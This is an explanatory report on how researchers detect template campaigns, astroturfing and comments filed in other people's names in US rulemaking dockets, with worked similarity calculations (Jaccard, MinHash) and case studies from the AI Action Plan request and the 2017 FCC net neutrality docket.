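# Detecting coordinated influence in public comments on AI rules

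## Comment dockets and the kinds of coordination

Public comments are written submissions that people, companies and other organisations send to a government body while it prepares a rule or policy. US federal agencies keep them in a docket, the official file of a proceeding, along with the agency's own documents. Governments planning rules on artificial intelligence have gathered thousands of comments and published many of them, so researchers can compare the texts by computer to find copied letters, recurring arguments and studies that many submitters cite.

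Such patterns can show that comments have a common source. Three other questions need separate answers: whether the submitters disclose that source, whether the people named on the comments exist and agreed to send them, and whether the comments changed the rule. Public argument about comment campaigns often treats an answer to one of these four questions as an answer to all of them.

### Notice and comment

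The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the procedure by which most US agencies make binding rules. Under section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, an agency first publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must cite the agency's legal authority and give either the terms of the rule or a description of the issues. Interested persons may then submit "written data, views, or arguments". After considering the relevant material, the agency publishes the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect. General statements of policy are exempt, and an agency can skip the notice for good cause. Agencies publish about 3,700 proposed rules a year, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a review of comment practices at ten agencies by the Government Accountability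 Office (GAO), Congress's audit arm.

Section 553 does not expressly require agencies to answer comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that the courts created this duty. For decades, judges treated agency silence on an important objection as a sign that the rule was arbitrary. Then, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court described the duty to consider and respond to "significant" comments as a procedural requirement of the APA itself. Courts commonly treat a comment as significant if it is relevant and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. An agency may pass over comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document.

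Judges can disagree about whether a comment requires an answer. Levin describes two tax cases about one Treasury regulation, both involving the same comment from the New York Landmarks Conservancy. The Eleventh Circuit held that the Treasury had answered the comment too cursorily, while the Sixth Circuit held that it needed no answer. Agencies do not have to answer each copy of a repeated comment separately, and they routinely give one response to any number of identical letters.

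### Requests for information and the AI Action Plan

Many AI dockets contain no proposed rule. They begin with a request for information (RFI), which asks for views without proposing anything binding. On a plain reading, the duties in section 553 apply only to proposed rules and not to RFIs, so the agency does not have to respond to the comments or explain what it concluded from them, and a submitter it ignores cannot challenge the lack of a response in court.

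The largest AI example in the United States carried few obligations. On 6 February 2025 the National Science Foundation, acting for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published a notice called *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025). It invited views on any AI topic, from chips and energy to intellectual property and export controls. Submitters had until 15 March to respond by email or post. The notice asked each person or institution for a single response of at most 15 pages, with the filer's name. Each response also had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse its contents without attribution. The notice committed the government only to considering the comments. The reuse clause makes influence harder to trace, because the government can copy a passage from a comment into the plan without citing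 it. The finished plan does not bind agencies, unlike the related executive orders discussed alongside it in IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by an association of privacy professionals.

The government's networking research office published 10,068 responses. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), attributes 9,313 of them, about 93%, to individuals. The remaining 755 match IAPP's count of responses from organisations. About 40% of the individuals' submissions were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, despite the instruction to give a name. About 95% of them concerned AI and copyright, many focusing on the effects on artists, and over 90% were negative, extremely short and without policy substance.

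Thousands of short, angry comments on one topic could come from an organised campaign or from thousands of illustrators and writers with the same grievance. Copied wording would help to distinguish the two, but some of it may be missing. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the page where the office posted the responses, staff first removed "any duplicative or non-responsive submissions". The page doesn't give the number removed or the test for a duplicate. The figure of 10,068 therefore counts only the submissions that remained, and a search for identical letters in the published set will understate how many people sent them.

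### What a comment record holds

A record in a docket usually consists of the comment's text, any attached files, a date and whatever the submitter entered about themselves, which varies widely. GAO compared the forms that eight agencies used in December 2018 on regulations.gov, the government's main comment website. The comment itself was the only field that all eight required. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had no field for a name, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required a first name, a last name and an organisation. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a newer version of the form for commenting on workplace-safety rules. Commenters must choose "individual", "organization" or "anonymous" and pass a reCAPTCHA test, which is meant to stop automated filing.

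Many agencies accept comments by post or email as well as through the website. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs its own system, which lets outside software file comments directly and in bulk.

No docket field records who paid for a comment, who drafted it or what earlier drafts looked like. The record does not prove identity either, because the APA does not require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to check the names they receive. For GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), auditors wrote to people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies between 2013 and 2017. Depending on the agency, between 48% and 87% confirmed that they had sent the comment, and between 5% and 30% said they had not. Some of those who said no may have forgotten, since years had passed. The survey could not reach people who left no email address, and at eight of the ten agencies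 most comments had none.

Agencies also differ in how they post copies. When a group delivers a mass mailing to the Fish and Wildlife Service, staff upload one sample letter, list the organising group as the submitter and keep a running tally in a field for duplicates, according to the agency's *How We Handle Your Comments*. Other agencies post every copy. The same campaign could thus appear as one record in one docket and 40,000 in another, and software that counts matching texts would give very different results.

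### Coordination and its neighbours

Comments are coordinated if they draw their wording, arguments or evidence from a common source, whether openly or not. The agency's own notice does not count as a common source, because otherwise every comment that answers its questions would qualify. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since people who share an interest have long petitioned governments together.

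The most visible form of coordination is the template campaign, in which many people submit the same letter or lightly edited copies of it. Astroturfing presents a campaign run by a hidden sponsor as spontaneous public opinion. A campaign counts as astroturfing because its sponsor is hidden, however similar or varied the comments are, since the sponsor can hand out one letter or commission a thousand different ones.

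A malattributed comment is filed under the name of someone who did not write or approve it, or who does not exist. The term comes from research for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. A comment marked "anonymous" is not malattributed, because it names nobody. GAO's category of false identity information is broader and includes placeholders such as "John Doe".

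A machine-generated comment is written by software, while automated filing means using software to submit comments, whoever wrote them. A script can submit a million copies of a letter that a person wrote, and a shopkeeper can have a chatbot draft a comment, read it over and send it under their own name. The use of software doesn't establish whether the named author agreed with the comment in either case.

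Influence is an effect on the rule or on the agency's reasons for it. Similarity between comments cannot establish influence, because influence depends on what happened after the comments arrived.

Three cases show that some of these terms can apply without the others. Suppose a union gives its members a letter about automated scheduling software, and 5,000 of them send it in under their own names with the union's logo at the top. This is coordination and a template campaign, and any program that compares texts will find it within minutes. But it is not astroturfing or malattribution, because the source is disclosed and the signatories are real and willing. The letter may be the only practical way for a warehouse worker to take part.

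Suppose two AI companies independently oppose a licensing requirement, each arguing that it would shut out smaller firms. Their comments are not coordinated, but they may well be very similar, because the companies face the same costs, answer the same questions from the agency and employ lawyers who have read the same cases. The comments might look no different if both companies had worked from a memo circulated by their trade association. The docket holds no drafting history, so the comments alone may not show whether the companies coordinated.

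In the third case, a trade group pays a contractor to file letters against a rule in the names of strangers. These comments are coordinated and malattributed, and they are also astroturfing because the group hides behind supposed members of the public. These labels don't always apply together. If the group concealed its role but recruited real supporters who knowingly signed what it wrote, the comments would still be astroturfing but would no longer be malattributed. A lone prankster who files under invented names produces malattributed comments without a sponsor. The contractor in the original case could also vary the wording from letter to letter, which would make the most serious abuse of the three cases harder to detect than the union's open campaign.

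### Why comments are not votes

According to guidance on regulations.gov, "the comment process is not a vote". Agencies have to justify a rule with reasoning and evidence, and one well-supported comment can outweigh a thousand form letters. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), for example, the Supreme Court suspended a federal air-pollution plan because the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to one objection. Justice Barrett, dissenting, argued that only one comment in a voluminous set had raised the point, and had done so ambiguously.

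*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (Balla and colleagues, 2022), which began as research for ACUS, is the fullest treatment of mass commenting from this angle. The researchers interviewed staff at the EPA, the FCC and other agencies in 2020 and examined the three types of comment separately. All three had appeared in the FCC's 2017 net neutrality docket, where New York's attorney general found 9.3 million comments under false identities. Even so, they concluded that such comments were not "a crisis for the regulatory state at this time". They knew of no evidence of widespread harm to the substance of rules, and they did not think that the comments generally undermined the integrity of the process. Their reasoning follows from the law. If an agency weighs arguments rather than counting comments, a million comments under false names should change little. They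 still saw burdens on agencies and recommended both simple and technical remedies. In June 2021 ACUS adopted a formal recommendation that encourages the use of de-duplication software and asks agencies to let people request the removal or anonymisation of comments falsely submitted in their names.

The reassurance is weaker because the interviews were not a representative sample and took place before chatbots that can write large numbers of varied letters came into general use. The argument also leaves out the effect of comment volume outside the agency. When the White House released the AI Action Plan comments, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, cited their "huge volume" as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI. Journalists and members of Congress can draw the same inference, and a campaign may be aimed at them more than at the officials who read the docket.

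The rule against counting comments also doesn't give everyone equal influence. Levin reports that the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg believes officials listen most closely to industry and other experienced participants, so rulemaking cannot give citizens an equal voice. Another scholar, Wendy Wagner, has argued that well-funded groups can bombard an agency with comments for strategic advantage. On her account, a few dozen long technical filings could burden an agency more than a large postcard campaign, because each filing may contain points the agency must answer.

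ACUS returned to the subject in October 2026, when it published a request for comments on how agencies process public comments in rulemaking. According to *ACUS Update* (2026), a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, the underlying project covers how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, how they use contractors, and how they buy and use software, including AI, for the work. The project concerns comment handling in general, so detecting coordination is at most a part of it.

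### Counting comments

Most dockets are small. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted 19.77 million published comments in 62,432 rulemaking dockets on regulations.gov. The average is about 317 per docket, but few dockets are close to it because the distribution is heavy-tailed, with a small number of dockets attracting enormous responses. The distribution roughly follows a power law, in which each doubling of size cuts the number of dockets that large by a constant factor, although a strict power law no longer fits recent years. Published comments grew from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. These figures exclude the FCC's dockets, which include the largest of all.

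A docket that passes 100,000 comments makes news, but for some time the reported total could be wrong. The form on regulations.gov asked anyone who attached a file whether it contained comments from more than one person or entity. A commenter who ticked "yes" could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the docket's total. For their July 2026 post *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, Christopher Marcum and Abigail Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket about wilderness lands. The total rose from 310 in the morning to over a million by the next day.

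Marcum and Haddad looked at the Office of Management and Budget's proposed rule on federal grants. McKenzie (2026), reporting for the American Institute of Physics, put the total at 496,769 comments when the comment period closed. Marcum and Haddad suspected that the real number was close to the roughly 50,000 comments posted at the time. They were right that the total was inflated, but their estimate was too low, since the agency had posted 164,654 comments by October.

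The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) established this from archived copies of the site's code. They also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules from the preceding 20 months. In most, the numbers of comments received and posted were close, but one maintenance order for a single Airbus model showed 656,575 received and 4 posted. They could not prove that someone had inflated the first number, but could think of no other explanation.

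The question had a legitimate use, since it let an organisation deliver its members' letters in one file. A reader who replied to the July post had audited every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and had found inflated numbers only from submitters that were not legitimate organisations. The reader feared that without bulk delivery, groups would send their supporters to the website one by one and clog the docket with copies, and thought it would be better to restrict bulk uploads to verified organisations.

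A gap between comments received and comments posted can also have a legitimate explanation. The EPA's docket for its Waters of the United States rule, which closed in October 2026 after the repair, showed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted, and the agency had posted 47 sample letters to represent mass campaigns. The site still shows uncorrected totals for dockets that closed before the repair. The wilderness docket, for example, lists 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 posted.

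## Template campaigns and near-duplicate detection

Template campaigns are the easiest form of coordination to find, because their letters share long runs of wording that two people would be very unlikely to write independently. Researchers look for them with near-duplicate detection, in which a program compares comments and flags those that match except for small changes. Researchers choose how the program measures similarity and how much difference it allows, and these choices can change how large a campaign appears.

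### Preparing the text

Many commenters type little or nothing into the comment box and upload a letter instead. For *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) collected 786,197 comments from EPA dockets between 2010 and 2022, and 57% of them consisted only of an attachment. A program that read only the comment box would find a vast number of matching comments, most of them some form of "See attached file(s)". To compare the letters, it has to extract text from PDFs and run character recognition on scanned pages. Errors in this process can make identical letters look different, and some files yield no text. For *DOCKET*, a dataset of 42.3 million comments to 44 US agencies, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) obtained usable text from about 71% of the comments on regulations.gov. For the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes federal guidance on AI, the share was only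 43%.

The program then converts everything to lower case and removes punctuation and extra spaces. It also removes boilerplate that comes from the agency, such as the docket title, questions that commenters copied out before answering, and the reuse statement that every response to the AI Action Plan request had to include. Suppose two strangers each write 20 words of their own and add the same 40-word statement. With three-word shingles, their comments would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though they share only the boilerplate. Many individuals' comments in that docket were extremely short, so leaving the boilerplate in could make unrelated comments look like a large campaign.

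Finally, the program cuts each text into shingles, which are runs of consecutive words or characters. With three-word shingles, the phrase "small businesses like mine" becomes "small businesses like" and "businesses like mine". The overlap preserves most of the word order, which a plain list of words would lose. Longer shingles rarely match by chance, but changing one word alters more of them.

### Comparing two letters

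One template in the AI Action Plan docket begins "I am an everyday American". Szymczak (2025), writing as an illustrator who owns a small visual design business, submitted a version as *Comment on FR Doc # 2025-02305*. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of the evidence cited in AI docket comments, prints two versions side by side, one from a business owner and one from an artist in the animation industry. Both object that AI companies trained their systems on artists' work without consent and now want exemptions from copyright law. Szymczak's letter warns that these companies "threaten to destroy" thousands of American "small businesses like mine". The animation artist's letter has "middle class jobs" in the same place.

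Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct shingles in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Szymczak's version has 22 words from "threaten to destroy" to the end of the sentence, and therefore 20 three-word shingles. The same part of the animator's version has 21 words and 19 shingles. The two share 4 shingles before the changed phrase and 10 after it, for a total of 14. Together they contain 20 + 19 − 14 = 25 distinct shingles, so their Jaccard similarity is 14/25, or 0.56. Anyone would recognise the two passages as the same text, but their similarity score is low because the edit breaks every shingle that includes a changed word.

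The sentence begins with another 13 words that are identical in both letters. Including them raises the score to 27/38, or 0.71. The same edit lowers the score less in a longer text, so a threshold that works well for two-page letters may miss edited copies of a one-paragraph letter.

To calculate indel similarity, researchers count the fewest insertions and deletions (indels) that would turn one text into the other, divide by the combined length of the two texts, and subtract the result from 1. Turning Szymczak's clause into the animator's takes four word deletions and three insertions. The clauses have 43 words between them, so their similarity is 1 − 7/43, or 0.84. Counting characters instead of words gives somewhat different scores.

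A third approach comes from the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, whose *Public Pressure* examines who organises mass comments. Judge-Lord's program moves a ten-word window through each comment and marks every word in a ten-word phrase that also appears in another comment. In the artists' sentence, it would mark everything except the changed phrase, because the identical passages on either side are each longer than ten words.

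| Measure (Szymczak's version / animator's version) | From "threaten to destroy" onwards | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word shingles | 20 / 19 | 33 / 32 |
| Shared shingles | 14 | 27 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Indel similarity, counting words | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Words in a shared ten-word phrase | 12 of 22 / 12 of 21 | 31 of 35 / 31 of 34 |

The measures also react differently to larger changes. Suppose a campaign swaps the two halves of a 300-word letter. Almost all the three-word shingles survive, so the Jaccard similarity stays at about 0.99. Indel similarity falls to about 0.5, because converting one version to the other requires deleting half the letter and reinserting it at the other end. A campaign that only shuffled its paragraphs could therefore escape an Indel threshold of 0.90 but would be easy to detect with Jaccard similarity.

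Jaccard similarity works badly when someone pastes a short template into a long comment. If a 2,000-word submission contains a 100-word template, the Jaccard similarity is only about 0.05. The ten-word window measures overlap separately in each direction, showing that all of the template appears in the submission and that it makes up 5% of the submission. The method is therefore useful for finding talking points that organisations have borrowed as well as whole copied letters.

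A shared ten-word phrase can still have an innocent explanation. In comments on a payday-lending rule, Judge-Lord's program matched 24 words of a university policy brief to the agency's notice. Those words came from the titles of two studies that both documents cited. In the same docket, the program linked handwritten letters from one company's campaign, partly through their printed headers and footers, so removing headers and footers as clutter would have discarded useful evidence.

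### Searching a whole docket

Comparing every pair among n comments takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. The 10,068 published responses on the AI Action Plan make 50,677,278 pairs, which a single computer can manage if each comparison is fast. A docket with a million comments makes about 500 billion pairs. The comments in most pairs are unrelated, so the program needs a way to find likely matches without examining every pair.

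The usual solution is MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder described in 1997. A hash function turns each shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same shingle, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each comment. Each distinct shingle across two comments is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The comments' minimums match only if the shingle with that number appears in both, so the probability of a match equals the Jaccard similarity.

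A single match is weak evidence that two comments are similar, so the program repeats the process with, say, 100 different hash functions. Each comment, whatever its length, gets a signature of 100 numbers. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the comments' Jaccard similarity, with a typical error of about 0.05 when the true similarity is 0.56.

Comparing signatures is quicker than comparing texts, but there are still 500 billion pairs. A step called banding reduces the number. The program divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and sorts the comments by the contents of each band. It compares two comments more closely only if at least one of their bands is identical. For a pair with Jaccard similarity s, all r numbers in a given band match with probability s^r. The band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b.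 The probability that the program considers the pair is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of 5 numbers, P is over 0.99 for a pair with similarity 0.8 and less than 0.01 for a pair with similarity 0.2. At 0.56, the score of the artists' clauses, P is about 0.68, so roughly a third of such pairs would never reach the closer comparison. Using 25 bands of 4 numbers raises P for these pairs to about 0.92, but it also sends about 4% of the pairs with similarity 0.2 to the closer comparison, roughly six times as many as before, which adds a great deal of work in a large docket.

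After banding, the program can calculate the exact similarity of the remaining pairs and apply a threshold. With three-word shingles and a Jaccard threshold of 0.7, the artists' full sentence would just pass, but the clause alone would fail.

After finding matching pairs, the program groups them. If it groups comments whenever a match links them, directly or through other comments, chains can form. Letter A may match B, and B may match C, while A and C have little in common after two rounds of editing. Such a chain can accurately show how supporters adapted a template, but it can also join separate campaigns because one comment quotes both.

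Someone has to read samples from the groups, especially pairs close to the threshold, to see whether a match comes from a template, a long quotation from the rule, or one organisation that uploaded the same letter twice. They should also read pairs just below the threshold to see what the program is missing.

Some researchers use a method that needs much less computation. *When Models Disagree* (2026) describes a program used on comments on a federal food and nutrition rule. It cleaned each text, converted the first 500 characters into a single hash, and grouped comments with the same hash. Of 1,260 comments, 475 were near-duplicates of one of nine campaign templates. The program treated texts shorter than 350 characters as unique, because short openings are more likely to match by accident. This method works well if people add personal remarks at the end of a letter. It would fail on the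 artists' template, because senders describe their own work in the first sentence, and even a small change there produces a completely different hash.

### Templates in AI dockets

Tran and colleagues had to find duplicate comments because they wanted to analyse the evidence in substantive submissions, and copies from mass campaigns would have added nothing new. They began with 13,698 comments from 40 AI dockets at ten federal agencies. Within each docket, their program first looked for exact copies, then calculated Indel similarity for every pair and flagged pairs above 0.90.

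Tran and colleagues read 40 of the exact-duplicate pairs and all 47 near-duplicate pairs. The near-duplicates differed in minor ways, such as other personal details or a few missing sentences, and the researchers concluded that 0.90 was a suitable threshold. Their check is good evidence that the flagged pairs were real copies. They do not report a similar check of the pairs the program rejected, so their results do not show how many copies fell below 0.90. The artists' full sentence scores 0.899 before rounding if one counts words, although Tran and colleagues compared whole documents, not sentences.

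The number of pairs is also a poor measure of a campaign's size. Ten letters that all match each other make 45 pairs, so 47 pairs could come from about a dozen comments, or from as many as 94 if each matches only one other.

Neither number is a count of templates in AI dockets, because Tran and colleagues had already excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about three-quarters of what they collected. They had a sound reason, since earlier research suggested that short comments rarely contain much evidence. But form letters are often short too, so the exclusion could have removed most of them before the search for duplicates began.

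Tran and colleagues describe 2,024 of the excluded submissions as "form comments". They seem to mean comments typed into a web form, not form letters, because elsewhere they distinguish typed comments from PDF attachments. Some of the 2,024 may be copies of a template, but the figure doesn't show how many.

Several versions of the artists' letter also got past an earlier filter, in which NITRD removed submissions it considered duplicative before publishing the AI Action Plan responses. This suggests that the staff looked for exact copies or repeated filings by the same person and did not remove edited templates. The number of artists who sent the letter is unknown.

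No one appears to have published a full count of duplicates in any AI docket. The large dataset by Spangher and colleagues contains no comments submitted to the National Science Foundation, which issued the AI Action Plan request. It does include 3,644 usable comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that has held consultations on AI accountability and openly released models. None of these comments belongs to a group of more than 100 near-duplicates, so a large template campaign in that agency's AI dockets is unlikely, unless the letters varied too much for the matching program to group them.

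The public record also doesn't show who wrote or circulated the artists' template. Szymczak's letter names no organisation behind its wording. Members of the entertainment industry sent a joint statement to the same consultation and posted it as an open petition, *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*. But the statement opens with different words, is written on behalf of a group rather than an individual, and doesn't establish a link to the letter. A union, a trade association or one artist who shared a draft with friends could have written the template.

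The record of Szymczak's comment lists its submission type as "API", meaning that software transferred it into the system. The government had asked for responses by email or post, so its own staff may have used software to load what they received. The "API" label therefore does not necessarily mean that a campaign automated the filing.

The shared wording is strong evidence of a common source, which is not disclosed. This evidence does not justify calling the letter astroturfing, which requires a sponsor who is hiding. The personal details suggest that at least some senders adapted the letter to their own circumstances. That fits willing participation, though text alone cannot confirm it.

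### Who organises campaigns

Rulemaking dockets outside AI provide much better figures. Spangher and colleagues ran MinHash on 10.79 million comments from regulations.gov and sorted them into 7.94 million groups. Nearly all the groups contained a single comment, but 424 had more than 1,000 each, and together these held 20.3% of all comments. The largest contained 98,422 copies of one letter, sent to the Interior Department in 2017 for its review of national monuments.

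Brookings' *More than spam?* looked for the sponsors of such campaigns on 359 rules that the EPA proposed between 2007 and 2014. The EPA runs its own plagiarism software on incoming comments. When it finds a group of identical letters, it posts one as a sample, states how many it received and labels the record as a mass comment campaign. The study used these labels to find campaigns, then identified their sponsors where possible. It found campaigns on 57 of the rules (16%), and 33 of those rules had three or more.

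Advocacy groups sponsored three and a half times as many campaigns as industry did, and their campaigns were larger on average, with 14,083 comments against 6,556. However, 11 campaigns by energy and electricity producers averaged 32,138 comments, more than those of any leading environmental group. The Sierra Club ran 65 campaigns, and the Natural Resources Defense Council collected 254,008 comments supporting President Obama's Clean Power Plan. Only five of the 57 rules had an industry campaign without a matching one from advocacy groups.

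Industry campaigns were much less likely to name their sponsor. Their letters often stated only the sender's role, as in "I am a poultry producer". A farmer who signs such a letter may sincerely agree with it, but an official reading the docket would not learn which organisation wrote it. The Brookings study left out the sponsor type for campaigns whose organiser it could not identify, so its totals may undercount industry campaigns.

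The EPA's 2014 proposal for the Waters of the United States rule, which defined the waters protected by federal pollution law, attracted more than a million comments. About 90% were identical comments from organised campaigns. Opponents ran 47 campaigns with over 27,000 commenters in total, including the American Farm Bureau Federation's "Ditch the Rule". A single Natural Resources Defense Council campaign supported the rule with 108,076 comments, about four times as many. Someone counting campaigns could conclude that opposition was intense, and someone counting comments that support was overwhelming, but neither count measures what the wider public thought.

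In the Brookings study, 57% of campaigns asked the EPA to adopt its proposal as written. Another 30% wanted stricter standards, 6% wanted weaker ones, and 8% wanted the agency to drop the rule. One explanation is that most of the study period fell under the Obama administration, whose environmental proposals the main organisers tended to like. Judge-Lord's study of federal agencies from 2005 to 2020 supports this explanation. Most commenters favoured draft rules under Obama and opposed them under Trump, in line with the politics of the groups that recruited them.

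Judge-Lord assembled thousands of campaigns and combined text matching with hand-coding to identify the organisations behind them. Just 100 organisations had mobilised more than 80% of all comments. Most were public interest groups, and many lobbied in the same coalitions. Astroturf campaigns were rare, and almost all appeared in response to a large campaign by a public interest group.

The finding that astroturfing is rare needs some caution, because a competent hidden sponsor leaves much less evidence than an organisation that puts its logo on a letter. This is a practical concern, since Brookings found that industry often left its name off its letters. Judge-Lord's figures show that openly organised campaigns account for most mass commenting, but they give only a lower limit for hidden campaigns.

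Judge-Lord's 80% seems to conflict with Spangher and colleagues' finding that 72.6% of comments had no near-duplicate, partly because some agencies post only one sample letter from each campaign. Spangher and colleagues' dataset contains only 22 groups of more than 100 copies from over 5,000 EPA dockets, although campaigns often target the EPA. The two studies also cover different years, and Judge-Lord could link a personalised letter to its organiser even if MinHash would have treated it as unique. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that their program misses campaigns that reorder sentences or substitute synonyms.

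### Clutter or participation

Critics dismiss mass campaigns as "notice and spam". A person can send a form letter in less than a minute, and an agency learns nothing more about the rule from the ten-thousandth copy than from the first. Many templates contain little detail. In the Brookings study, only 25% of advocacy groups' campaigns referred to a specific part of the proposed rule, compared with 45% of industry's. The rest relied on broad statements such as "I value clean air". Some legal scholars go further and argue that mass comments damage rulemaking, which should depend on careful deliberation rather than expressions of preference.

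Judge-Lord disagrees with both the dismissal and the ideal behind it. People seldom lobby a federal agency alone, and comparing a citizen's form letter with a law firm's submission overlooks how the two are connected. The organisation that distributes the letter usually files its own detailed comment, and the letters show that it has supporters. On this view, a form letter is more like a signature on a petition than a failed attempt at legal analysis.

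Judge-Lord tested two explanations of who runs comment campaigns. One is that campaigns follow the usual pattern of lobbying, so the wealthiest interests run most of them to create an impression of public support. The other is that campaigns are a way to expand a conflict, so they come mainly from groups with less money but more sympathisers, which gain by drawing the public and politicians into a dispute that would otherwise stay among insiders. The evidence fits the second explanation better. The Brookings study also supports it, since industry contacts the EPA directly far more often than advocacy groups do, while advocacy groups run most of the comment campaigns.

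The Sierra Club is "less-resourced" only relative to the industries it opposes. It is a large national organisation with staff, mailing lists and a long history of lobbying. If 100 organisations recruit most commenters, they also decide which rules the public hears about. A small community group with a serious complaint may have no way to run a campaign. Mass commenting can therefore widen participation on a few prominent rules while most others receive almost no attention.

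Organisers may also have aims beyond the rule itself. A campaign shows members that the group is active on their behalf, which can help it raise money and recruit people for later disputes. The group therefore has a reason to run campaigns even when it expects no effect on the agency's decision. This doesn't make the signers' views less sincere.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies count duplicate letters as a sign of public concern without treating each one as separate technical evidence. The EPA's practice of posting one sample letter with a tally already comes close to this. An official can read the argument once and see how many names are attached to it. However, the tally is informative only if those names belong to real people who agreed to sign, and text matching cannot establish either.

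## Comments filed in other people's names: the telecommunications dockets

The wording of a comment cannot show whether the person named on it agreed to it. Suppose a nurse finds a letter on an advocacy group's website, reads it and clicks "send". A contractor then takes her neighbour's details from a marketing list and files the same letter in the neighbour's name without permission. Only the second comment is malattributed, although the two texts are identical.

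Researchers look at the information filed with the text of a comment, such as email addresses and submission times. Some patterns raise suspicion, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Why it raises suspicion | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One email address on many comments | One person may be filing under several names | A family or an office may share an address |
| Disposable email addresses | Nobody can contact the supposed sender later | Some people want to keep their real address off a public website |
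| Thousands of comments in the same second | Software is filing them | A group may collect real signatures and upload them together |
| Names in alphabetical order | The filer may be working through a purchased or stolen list | A group may sort its real signatures before uploading them |
| Details that match a leaked database | The filer may have copied them from it | Many people's details have leaked at some time |
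| Sentences built from interchangeable phrases | Someone may want copies to look like separate letters | A website may let real supporters choose the phrases |

### The 2017 net neutrality docket

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers must treat all data equally, without blocking some websites or charging others for faster delivery. Under President Obama, the FCC adopted strong net neutrality rules based on Title II of the Communications Act, which lets the agency regulate companies as common carriers, like telephone networks. In April 2017 the FCC's new chairman, Ajit Pai, invited public comment on a proposal to repeal the rules. The comedian John Oliver urged television viewers to defend them, the broadband industry organised support for repeal, and by the end of August the FCC had received 21.7 million comments online. On 14 December the commissioners voted 3–2 for repeal.

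Almost anyone could file under almost any name. The FCC's form included a step for validating email addresses, but *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017), could confirm validation for only 3% of comments. The address example@example.com appeared on 7,513 comments, and nearly 17,000 comments gave the author's name as "Net Neutrality".

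Doubts about the comments arose within weeks. In May, the data scientist Jeffrey Fossett counted 440,000 copies of one comment against the rules, almost 40% of all comments filed by then (Fortune, 2017). About 97% of the other comments supported the rules. Some of the people named on suspicious comments told reporters that they had not written them.

### What the texts showed

Another data scientist, Jeff Kao, published a much larger text analysis in November. According to *Filtering Out the Bots* (Singel, 2018), Kao converted each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar comments lay close together, and then grouped neighbouring comments into about 150 clusters. Fortune (2017) reported that over 17 million comments were duplicates or close matches, many from what Kao called legitimate mailing campaigns. About 800,000 belonged to no cluster.

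One cluster held 1.3 million comments in favour of repeal that looked like individual letters. Software had built them from a template with interchangeable phrases. In *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings*, the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, took apart one sentence of this kind. It began with "I urge", "I advocate" or "I encourage", then asked the FCC to "overturn" or "rescind" one of several versions of Obama's "plan" or "scheme" to control "the web" or "broadband". The six slots had 3, 2, 4, 5, 3 and 4 options:

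3 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 versions

Two such sentences allow about two million different letters, and three allow about three billion, so a search for exact copies would find very few matches. But the template left a grammatical error in many letters, which called Obama's order "a exploitation of the open Internet". The word "a" was probably a fixed part of the template, which is correct before "betrayal" (another of the options) but not before "exploitation".

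Supporters of the rules also used fill-in-the-blank letters. The Technology Policy Institute found 325,498 copies of one opposing repeal. It also pointed out that such a letter is not fraudulent if a real person chose the words and signed it. The 1.3 million letters favoring repeal therefore showed that someone had disguised their common source, but not yet that anyone had stolen a name.

The Pew team used cosine similarity to measure how many comments were unique. This method compares how often the same terms occur in two texts and mostly ignores their order. The team treated comments scoring at least 0.95 as the same, and only 6% were unique by this test. The seven most common texts made up 38% of the docket, and six of them opposed the rules.

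Hitlin and colleagues also examined email addresses and submission times. About 57% of comments used a disposable email address or one that appeared on at least one other comment. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in a single second. The largest burst, at 2:57:15 p.m. on 19 July, contained 475,482 comments, almost all of them supporting the rules with text from the website battleforthenet.com. Two other bursts, six days apart in May, each contained exactly 86,237 comments, so someone may have uploaded the same file twice.

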